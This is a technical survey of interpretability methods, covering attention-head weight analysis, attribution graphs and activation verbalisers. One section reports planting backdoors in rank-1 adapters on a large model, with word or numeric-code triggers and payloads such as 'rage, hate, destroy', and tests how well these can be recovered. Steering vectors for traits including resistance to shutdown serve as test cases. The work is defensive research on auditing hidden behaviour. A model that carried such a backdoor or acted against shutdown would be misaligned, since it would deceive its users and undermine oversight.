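An attention head's weights determine how it responds to every possible input, so a researcher can study them without running the model on any text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) showed that a head's four weight matrices work in two pairs.

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head multiplies it by $W_V$ to get a short value vector, mixes the value vectors from different positions using the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the result by $W_O$ to write it back into the stream. Apart from the calculation of the attention weights, these steps are all linear, so the output at position $i$ is

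$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The attention weights come from comparing a query $W_Q x_i$ with a key $W_K x_j$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the match score is

$$(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ therefore determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes as a result. The head's behaviour depends only on these products. Rotating all the value vectors and reversing the rotation in $W_O$ would leave it unchanged, so it makes little sense to interpret one entry of a value vector by itself.

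In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, each $x_j$ is a token's embedding (ignoring its position), and both matrices become tables of token pairs. One table gives the match score between each token and each earlier token. The other shows how much the head changes each next-token score when it attends to a given token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

The tables can reveal mistakes that few people would think to look for in a corpus. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". But the second table doesn't depend on which token is attending, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often saw errors of this kind.

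They also found that most heads in these small models copy. To detect copying, they looked for sets of tokens that raise their own scores when a head attends to them, which correspond to positive eigenvalues of the second table. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model copy. The measure is good evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

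In a deeper model, a head reads a stream that earlier layers have already changed, so token embeddings only approximate its input.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested how well the approximation works in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their method, MAPS, uses the output-value matrix. For a source token with embedding $e_s$ and a target token with unembedding vector $u_t$, the score is

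$$M_{s,t} = u_t \cdot (W_{OV}\, e_s)$$

This is nearly the same calculation as for a steering value vector, with a token's embedding in place of the steering vector. In the earlier example, the head swaps the two entries of a vector. If "France" has the embedding (1, 0) and "Egypt" has (0, 1), the head writes (0, 1) for France and (1, 0) for Egypt. With the unembedding vectors (0, 2) for "Paris" and (2, 0) for "Cairo", Paris scores 2 and Cairo scores 0 for France, and the scores are reversed for Egypt.

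To check whether a head performs a function, such as naming capital cities, the researchers collected pairs of source and target tokens and counted how often the target was among the tokens the head scored highest for the source. They usually checked the top 10 for models with a vocabulary of about 50,000, where a random ranking would succeed 0.02 per cent of the time. They treated a head as performing the function if it succeeded on at least 15 per cent of the pairs. The 20 functions included giving a word's first letter, forming comparatives and translating English into French. The researchers also reversed the sign of the scores to find heads that suppress the target, and 20 to 36 per cent of the heads with an identified function suppressed at least one kind of target.

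The scores mostly agreed with what the heads did on real input. Elhelo and Geva ran Llama-3.1 8B on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and applied the unembedding to each head's output. When a head could attend only to the source token, the correlation between its scores and its outputs was 0.71 to 0.95 for 16 of 19 functions, but only 0.46 for matching companies with their products. For giving a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend normally, so the surrounding text can change what a head does.

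The researchers also removed the highest-scoring heads for a function and measured the model's accuracy on questions that require it. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Function | Accuracy before removal | Those heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
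| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the capital heads had almost no effect on other tasks, but removing the comparative heads lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92 to 63 per cent. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models. The researchers removed as many as 150 heads at once from Pythia, so the results show that the scores identify a useful group of heads, but they are weaker evidence about any single head.

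For a head with no suspected function, MAPS finds the tokens that the head affects most by dividing the length of $W_{OV}\,e_s$ by the length of $e_s$. It takes the 30 tokens with the largest ratios and lists the five highest-scoring targets for each. GPT-4o then looks for a pattern in the list and can answer that there is none. One head mapped "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". Across 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found a pattern for 62 per cent. The rate was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 per cent in the earliest and last ones. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o in 80 per cent of cases about whether a pattern existed.

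One pattern rarely describes everything a head does. In two small GPT-2 models, MAPS identified all the heads that earlier studies had found to copy names or supply capital cities, and it found other functions in each. In GPT-2 XL, 38 per cent of the heads with an identified function had functions in more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge, compared with 11 per cent in Llama-3.1 70B.

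MAPS also leaves out the query-key matrix, so it can't show when a head attends to a country. This matters a lot for the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. The output-value matrix of the circuit's second head shows only that the head copies tokens. To continue the pattern, the head must also attend to the right position, which depends on what the first head has written.

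### Activating two latents at once

For a group of latents, a researcher can make up a single number to maximise. Cardoso and colleagues tried this with pairs of latents, using ADAPT, their prompt search that combines beam search with token swaps. Adding the two activations together would be simplest, but a prompt could then score well by activating one latent very strongly and ignoring the other. They instead used the $L_{0.1}$ norm, as in the earlier work that applied EPO to SAE latents:

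$$\left( f_1^{\,0.1} + f_2^{\,0.1} \right)^{10}$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two activations. Raising a number to the power 0.1 makes the first small increase above zero count for a lot and later increases count for little. The table shows four pairs of activations with the same sum:

| Activations | Sum | $L_{0.1}$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 10,240 |
| 15 and 5 | 20 | about 9,000 |
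| 19 and 1 | 20 | about 4,970 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 20 |

The norm strongly favours prompts that activate both latents, though not necessarily equally. Its values are far larger than the activations, so the fluency penalty would need rescaling.

In the best example, one latent responds to text about the Marvel films and the other to text about magnets. For this pair, ADAPT found the prompt "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Tony Stark is an inventor in those films, so the two words "Stark magnet" fit both latents. Another prompt, for the Marvel latent and one that responds to words like "bit" and "little", ended with "Avengers is bits".

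ADAPT failed on some pairs of latents because it measures both activations on the same token. If one latent fires only on "bit" and the other only on "syn", no token can activate both. The search did better when one of the latents responded to a wide stretch of text, because the other could then fire on a particular word within it. Measuring each latent on the token that activates it most would remove the conflict, but the prompt might then just contain two unrelated words. The better measurement depends on whether the latents act at the same position in the circuit.

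Cardoso and colleagues call the experiment brief and give three example prompts but no success rate. They leave circuits to future work. Even a prompt that activates every latent in a circuit would show only that the latents can be active together, not which ones cause others to activate.

### Naming the nodes of a circuit

An attribution graph is a diagram of causes and effects inside a model on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activation it receives. Each transcoder latent therefore has a read direction in the MLP's input and a write direction in the MLP's output.

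The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the input tokens and the possible output tokens. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, computes the direct effect of each latent and input token on the other latents and on the output. In the simplest case, one latent's effect on another is its activation times the dot product of its write direction with the other's read direction. If the first latent has an activation of 4 and a write direction of (1, 2), and the second has a read direction of (3, 1), the effect is $4 \times 5 = 20$. The calculation requires the prompt and the weights, but no corpus.

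It also doesn't name the nodes. People annotate the finished graph in a browser, and they have to work out what each latent means from another source, usually the text that activates it most. To make a large graph readable, they also merge latents that seem to have related meanings. On the question about the country that makes champagne, for example, someone might merge latents for French wine, French cities and the French language into a node called "France". If the French wine latent actually responds to wine from any country, the merged node is partly wrong, even though every arrow in the graph may be correct.

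Attribution graphs therefore still rely on dataset search, but only once for each dictionary of latents. The arrows also help check labels in a way that top-activating text can't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' latent that activates on business text but promotes words about war would probably get a label such as "competition". In a graph for the phrase "trade war", an arrow from this latent to the output "war" would show that the label is incomplete. *circuit-tracer* can also set a latent to any value and show how the output changes. If turning off the "France" latents doesn't make "Paris" less likely, the label or the graph is probably wrong.

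The graph's error nodes can't be labelled. They represent the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. When much of the effect on the model's answer comes from these nodes, the labelled nodes explain little of it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

A graph of MLP latents also needs an explanation of why attention heads attend where they do. The query-key score is linear in the residual stream at each of the two positions, so if each residual stream is a sum of latents' write directions, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of latents. Suppose a latent at the current position has an activation of 2, one at an earlier position has an activation of 3, and $W_{QK}$ gives their directions a score of 0.5. The pair then contributes $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the query-key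 score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between latents and adds this information to attribution graphs. These explanations also depend on labels, so an error in the label of either latent in a pair would give a wrong reason for the attention.

### Adapters with a hidden trigger

A rank-1 adapter is the simplest component that links an input to an output, because it has one read vector and one write vector. A researcher can plant a known meaning in each vector, which allows a fair test of interpretation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 such adapters on Qwen3.6-27B as backdoors. In 32 of them, the trigger was an ordinary word and the payload was three words on an unrelated theme; for example, one adapter responds to Norway with "rage, hate, destroy". In the other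 16, the trigger was a three-digit code, such as 864, and the payload was a short list of phrases on one topic.

The adapters worked reliably. The themed ones fired on 97.7 per cent of new prompts with the trigger and on 2.0 per cent of ordinary sentences. The numeric ones fired on 95.3 per cent of prompts with the right code, 0.1 per cent of those with another adapter's code, and 4.5 per cent of those with a code that was wrong by one digit.

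The researchers gave each vector to the MAEM, their model trained to write activating text, and sampled 16 short texts. For comparison, they took the 16 best matches from up to 10 million 32-token passages. The table gives the percentage of texts that contained the trigger (for read vectors) or at least one payload word (for write vectors). The dataset search figures for themed adapters cover 16 of the 32 adapters.

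| Vector | Themed, MAEM | Themed, dataset search | Numeric, MAEM | Numeric, dataset search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read vector | 69% | 49% | 0% | 5% |
| Write vector | 85% | 2% | 21% | 2% |

For the Norway adapter, the first text from the read vector mentioned Norwegian researchers, and the first from the write vector included the phrase "the rage is contained behind walls". These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because at most 2 per cent of texts succeeded when scored against another adapter's target, and no texts for random directions did.

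Dataset search did fairly well on read vectors because the trigger words are common in web text, and the activations on those words match the vector. It also improved with more passages, from 38 per cent at 1.25 million to 49 per cent at 10 million. More text didn't help with the write vectors. No passage matched them much better than it would match a random direction, so the top-ranked passages were mostly there by chance.

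Someone with an unknown adapter should expect lower percentages, because the researchers tried both signs of each vector and kept the one whose texts named the target more often, which requires knowing the target. When they counted the texts for both signs together, 35 per cent named the themed trigger. A reader might still notice the trigger, since it would appear repeatedly in one of the two sets of texts.

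The numeric triggers failed in all 512 texts. About a quarter of these texts contained a number, and many were about equations, sums or running totals. The MAEM had apparently captured that the vector concerns numbers, but not which number. The adapters could distinguish similar codes, so the read vector must contain more information than the texts showed. De Schamphelaere and colleagues expected this failure, because the MAEM also often fails to activate SAE latents that respond to formatted digits.

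A partial answer may narrow the possibilities enough to test them all. For example, a researcher who suspects a numeric trigger could put each of the 1,000 three-digit codes into a sentence and measure how well the activation matches the read vector. With 20-token sentences, this would mean processing about 20,000 tokens. It would work only if the researcher guessed the right kind of number and the right kind of sentence.

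The low score for the payloads of numeric adapters is harder to explain, because those payloads were ordinary topics such as fantasy films and serotonin. Strict marking wasn't the main reason, since the score rose only from 21 to 31 per cent when the researchers also accepted texts on the right topic that used none of the payload words.

Part of the difficulty with write vectors is that what an adapter writes varies with the input, because the adapter sits inside an MLP whose gate strengthens or weakens each entry of the write vector. On prompts containing the trigger, the average difference between the backdoored model's activations and the original model's had a cosine of about 0.63 with the direction the adapter would write without the gate. But using this difference in place of the write vector gave similar results: 89 per cent of the texts for themed payloads named the payload, as did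 21 per cent of those for numeric adapters.

The read vector can also contain information about the payload. The lighthouse adapter has a payload about volcanoes, and one text from its read vector described "eruptions of lava from the lighthouse". About 20 per cent of the texts for themed read vectors named the payload. In an earlier experiment that used the same sentence pattern for every trigger, the problem was worse, and only 5 of 16 triggers were recoverable. Giving each trigger sentences about its own subject raised this to 22 of 32. Someone interpreting an adapter that someone else trained can't choose its training data, so a concept in the read vector's texts might be what the adapter produces rather than what triggers it.

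Adapters of higher rank combine several read and write vectors. As with the value vectors in an attention head, different sets of these vectors can add up to the same correction, so singular value decomposition is used to get a standard set to interpret. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried this on one rank-16 adapter trained with 17 backdoors, using an earlier text generator. Only seven of the backdoors worked, and the generator recovered four of their triggers and two of their payloads. The adapter's effect on the residual stream was concentrated in one or two directions, so the backdoors probably shared directions instead of each having its own.

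## How the methods compare on the same vectors

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested only the MAEM and dataset search on the backdoor adapters. On steering vectors, all at layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, they compared the MAEM, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the J-lens and dataset search. They did not include prompt search, SAE decomposition or activation oracles in that comparison.

### Picking a steering vector's concept from ten candidates

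The researchers built two sets of vectors for known concepts. The first has 334 vectors, one for each text concept in part of AxBench, each computed as a difference between average activations. The second has 119 BiPO vectors, which they trained to make the model express traits such as narcissism or resistance to being shut down.

GPT-5.6 Sol judged each method by reading its output for a vector and choosing the vector's concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. For the BiPO vectors, the candidates were five behaviours and their opposites, so mistaking a trait for its opposite counted as an error. The MAEM and the NLA each generated 64 texts per vector, and the judge read eight of them at a time. For dataset search, it read the eight best passages from 10 million tokens. For the J-lens, it read a language model's short summary of the top ten tokens.

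| What the judge read | 334 difference vectors | 119 BiPO vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM texts | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens summary | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Dataset passages | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Text from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Labelled texts that express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Texts from untrained Qwen, given the vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The MAEM and the NLA did not differ significantly on either set, and both did clearly better than the J-lens and dataset search. The MAEM's texts were a quarter as long as the NLA's. With one text per difference vector instead of eight, the MAEM still reached 93.7 per cent and the NLA 90.4 per cent, while dataset search fell to 42.8 per cent.

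To check the judge, the researchers replaced the MAEM's texts with texts for a different vector. The judge chose the other vector's concept 97 per cent of the time for the difference vectors and 86 per cent for the BiPO vectors. Its choices therefore depended on the texts and not just on which candidates seemed likely.

Text from the steered model did about as well on the BiPO vectors as either trained method. The researchers produced it by adding the vector at every position and sampling from an empty prompt. They chose the strength after seeing the judge's results, which someone with an unknown vector couldn't do. However, their figures suggest another way to choose it. They also counted degenerate texts, meaning ones that were too short, repeated themselves or contained too few letters:

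| Length of the added vector, relative to a typical activation | Difference vectors identified | Degenerate texts | BiPO vectors identified | Degenerate texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31.4% | 49% | 23.9% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 75.1% | 7% | 64.7% | 28% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 2% | 86.8% | 21% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 0% | 79.1% | 41% |

In both sets, the strength that produced the fewest degenerate texts also led to the most identified vectors. Counting degenerate texts doesn't require knowing the concept, so it could be a practical way to set the strength, although this result comes from only one model and four strengths.

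The only other comparison here that includes steering had a similar result. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on bad advice, and the Activation Difference Lens, which uses steering, did better on average than the trained verbalisers.

### Typical mistakes

For a vector representing calls to action, the MAEM generated examples such as "Discover the wave impact now!", and the NLA described marketing copy. The J-lens returned adjectives such as "captivating" and "thrilling", which led the judge to choose "instances of the word 'show'" instead. For a BiPO vector about removing safety precautions, the J-lens tokens included "freedom" and "restrictions", which indicated the topic but not whether the vector promotes or opposes removing precautions. The judge chose the opposite behaviour, support for oversight.

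The MAEM did poorly on concepts about the form of a text. For "structured lists", all 64 of its texts were lists, but their items were about politics. The judge based its decision on the content, so the test counted this as a failure even though the texts showed the concept.

The results above also leave out 166 AxBench concepts about code and mathematics, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues report separately. The MAEM identified 69.5 per cent of the code vectors and 42.1 per cent of the mathematics vectors, and the NLA identified 67.2 and 50.0 per cent. Labelled examples scored only 82.8 and 50.0 per cent, so some of these concepts are hard to recognise even from good examples. Over all 500 concepts, the MAEM scored 85.0 per cent, the NLA 83.0 per cent and dataset search 48.8 per cent.

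### Naming a concept that the text never states

In a second test, the vectors were activations from prompts, and the methods had to name a concept without a list of candidates. The prompts were of three kinds:

- 102 short passages that imply a concept, such as one about a telegram and a ration book that implies war
- 92 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact
- 21 topics that the model had to focus on, or that the prompt merely mentioned, while it copied an unrelated sentence

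The table shows how often the target word appeared in any of a method's eight texts or, for the J-lens, among its top tokens.

| Method | Implied concepts | Intermediate facts | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| NLA | 48.0% | 81.5% | 38.1% |
| J-lens, layer 42 | 10.8% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| J-lens, eight layers from 36 to 50 | 15.7% | 41.3% | 21.4% |
| Dataset search | 8.8% | 31.5% | 2.4% |
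| Patchscopes | 2.9% | 19.6% | 4.8% |

The NLA did best on the first two kinds of prompt and was level with the MAEM on the third. Its longer descriptions don't fully explain this, because it still scored 45.1 and 67.4 per cent on the first two when the researchers cut each description to 64 tokens. Its lead on implied concepts is less certain, because its difference from the MAEM was not significant when Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the texts named the concept and the researchers corrected for Claude's tendency to say yes.

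The MAEM sometimes reproduced the form of a prompt but changed the fact. For example, one prompt asked which ocean borders the country most famous for Carnival. In seven of eight texts, the MAEM wrote a similar question about Jamaica, whereas all eight NLA descriptions named Brazil. Steering vectors usually don't come from a single prompt, so the NLA may not have this advantage when interpreting them.

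The J-lens results depended heavily on the layers used. The J-lens scored 25.0 per cent on the intermediate facts with layers 28 to 42 and 58.7 per cent with layers 42 to 56. The facts apparently become readable with the lens mostly after layer 42, the only layer the MAEM was trained to read. Comparing methods at a single layer is fair in that they all get the same vector, but it can make a method look worse than it would at its best layer. Gong and colleagues compared their Concept Lens with Oracle Lens at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B because the public version of Oracle Lens reads activations there.

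### Why dataset search does better on SAE latents

Dataset search scored highest at describing SAE latents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 describe each of 512 latents from examples, then scored the descriptions with Delphi's detection and fuzzing tests. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

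| Source of the description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 dataset passages | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| 16 MAEM texts | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| 4 NLA descriptions | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| NLA text, used as the description | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Description of a different latent | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The descriptions based on dataset passages did better on detection because they matched 71 per cent of the activating passages, compared with 38 per cent for the MAEM-based descriptions.

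A method can do well on one task and poorly on the other, because very specific texts can identify a concept without showing how broad it is. Suppose a direction represents animals, and every generated text is about wolves in winter. A judge choosing between "animals" and "tax law" would get the answer right. But a judge using the description "wolves in winter" to predict which passages activate the direction would wrongly reject passages about goldfish.

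Using the strongest examples explains only part of the problem, because the dataset passages were also the strongest in their corpus. But those passages came from 16 different documents, while the MAEM's texts for a latent tend to resemble one another. The MAEM-based descriptions missed more passages at every activation level. Even the descriptions based on dataset passages matched only 37 per cent of the most weakly activating passages, so showing only strong examples hurts both methods.

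A narrow set of texts doesn't always lead to a worse description. For a latent that responds to "perpetuate", the MAEM's texts also included "propagate". The description based on those texts scored 88 per cent on detection, while the one based on dataset passages scored 72 per cent. The researchers picked this latent from the few on which the MAEM had its largest advantage.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the test passages came from a corpus, as the dataset examples did, and the dataset examples contained nearly twice as much text as the MAEM's. Claude also refused to describe some latents, and did so more often when the examples were generated. Counting each refusal as a guess changes the detection scores to 80.7 per cent for dataset passages and 66.0 per cent for the MAEM, but doesn't change the ranking.

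### How much the ten-candidate test proves

Choosing from ten candidates is much easier than naming a concept. Suppose a method's texts always fit the right concept but also fit a share $p$ of the others, and the judge guesses among the candidates that fit. If the nine wrong candidates are random, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1 - (1 - p)^{10}}{10\,p}$$

Texts that fit 17 of the other 333 concepts would score about 80 per cent. Texts that fit three others would score 96 per cent, about the same as the MAEM. A high score therefore shows that the texts rule out most concepts, but they could still fit a few similar ones.

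Denamganaï recommends testing against alternatives that are as specific as the right answer. For a formality vector, for example, the alternatives should include politeness, legal language and long sentences. Denamganaï's NLA test became much harder when the alternatives differed from the description by only one claim.

The researchers also knew every concept in advance and treated its name as the right answer. If a vector had captured an unintended difference between the texts used to build it, a method that correctly reported this would have scored lower. The judge had to choose one of the ten, even if none fit.

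AxBench vectors of the same genre were built with the same negative texts, so they are very similar (median cosine 0.73), which may also have affected the ranking. A dataset passage can match what these vectors have in common and reveal little about the individual concept. Subtracting their average before searching might give better passages. Searching more than 10 million tokens might also help, although in the backdoor test more text helped with the read vectors but not the write vectors.

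The people who built the MAEM also designed this comparison. The NLA they tested was trained for Qwen3.6-27B using low-rank adapters and wasn't one of the four that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released. A better-trained NLA might score higher. The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but its content filter blocked 66 per cent of the MAEM's sets of texts and 29 per cent of the NLA's, so they reasonably switched to GPT-5.6 Sol. They also published the results on which their method lost. Still, an independent team would need to repeat the comparison on other models and layers before anyone could treat the ranking as settled.

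### What a stricter test would include

For a stricter test, one group could build the vectors and keep their labels secret from the people running the methods. Some vectors should mix two concepts or contain a deliberate fault, such as the skewed topics that Xenos and colleagues used. These would show whether a method finds what is in the vector or only what its maker intended.

The methods should also be tested on naming the concept without a list. The scoring then has to penalise vague answers, because "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï suggests measuring how informative a description is by $-\log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of activations it is true of. In base 2, a description that is always true scores 0, and one true of 1 in 1,000 activations scores about 10. Only correct descriptions would earn this score.

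De Schamphelaere and colleagues included random directions in their backdoor test but don't report a score for them in the steering-vector test. Adding random vectors to that test and allowing the judge to answer "none of these" would show how often each method produces a convincing description of something meaningless.

When nobody can label a vector, the test could score predictions instead of names. Hiramatsu and colleagues used a similar test to filter the components of their steering vectors. They steered the model with each component on new instructions, and a judge scored from 0 to 2 how well each response matched the component's label. They kept only components with an average score above 1. The same procedure could score a description from an NLA or a lens, with the score for a description of another vector as a baseline.

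However, correct predictions about steering wouldn't settle what a vector represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many different directions can have equivalent effects on a model's behaviour, because changes along many directions barely affect the output. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the later layers use only the first. Adding $(2, 0)$ or $(2, 5)$ then has the same effect on the output, but the two vectors have a cosine of only 0.37 and would match different texts. A full test would therefore also check whether the description predicts which new texts match the vector.

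A fair comparison also requires testing the methods under the same conditions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* retrains three verbalisers, including activation oracles and LatentQA, on the same data, and evaluates them alongside SelfIE and Patchscopes on one test set. The retraining rules out differences in training data as an explanation for the results. The comparison also required changes to some methods. SelfIE, for instance, received one activation copied into five positions and a question instead of its usual request for a summary. The test questions cover the gist and details of a text, so steering vectors would need different ones.

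Another approach is to measure whether a method helps someone do a practical task. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with models that have hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with a standard set of tools plus, for example, the answers of an activation oracle or the output of a logit lens. A version for steering vectors could give an agent the results of one method at a time and ask it to predict how the steered model will answer new prompts. The comparison should include samples of steered text, since they take little compute to generate and did about as well as the trained methods on the BiPO vectors.
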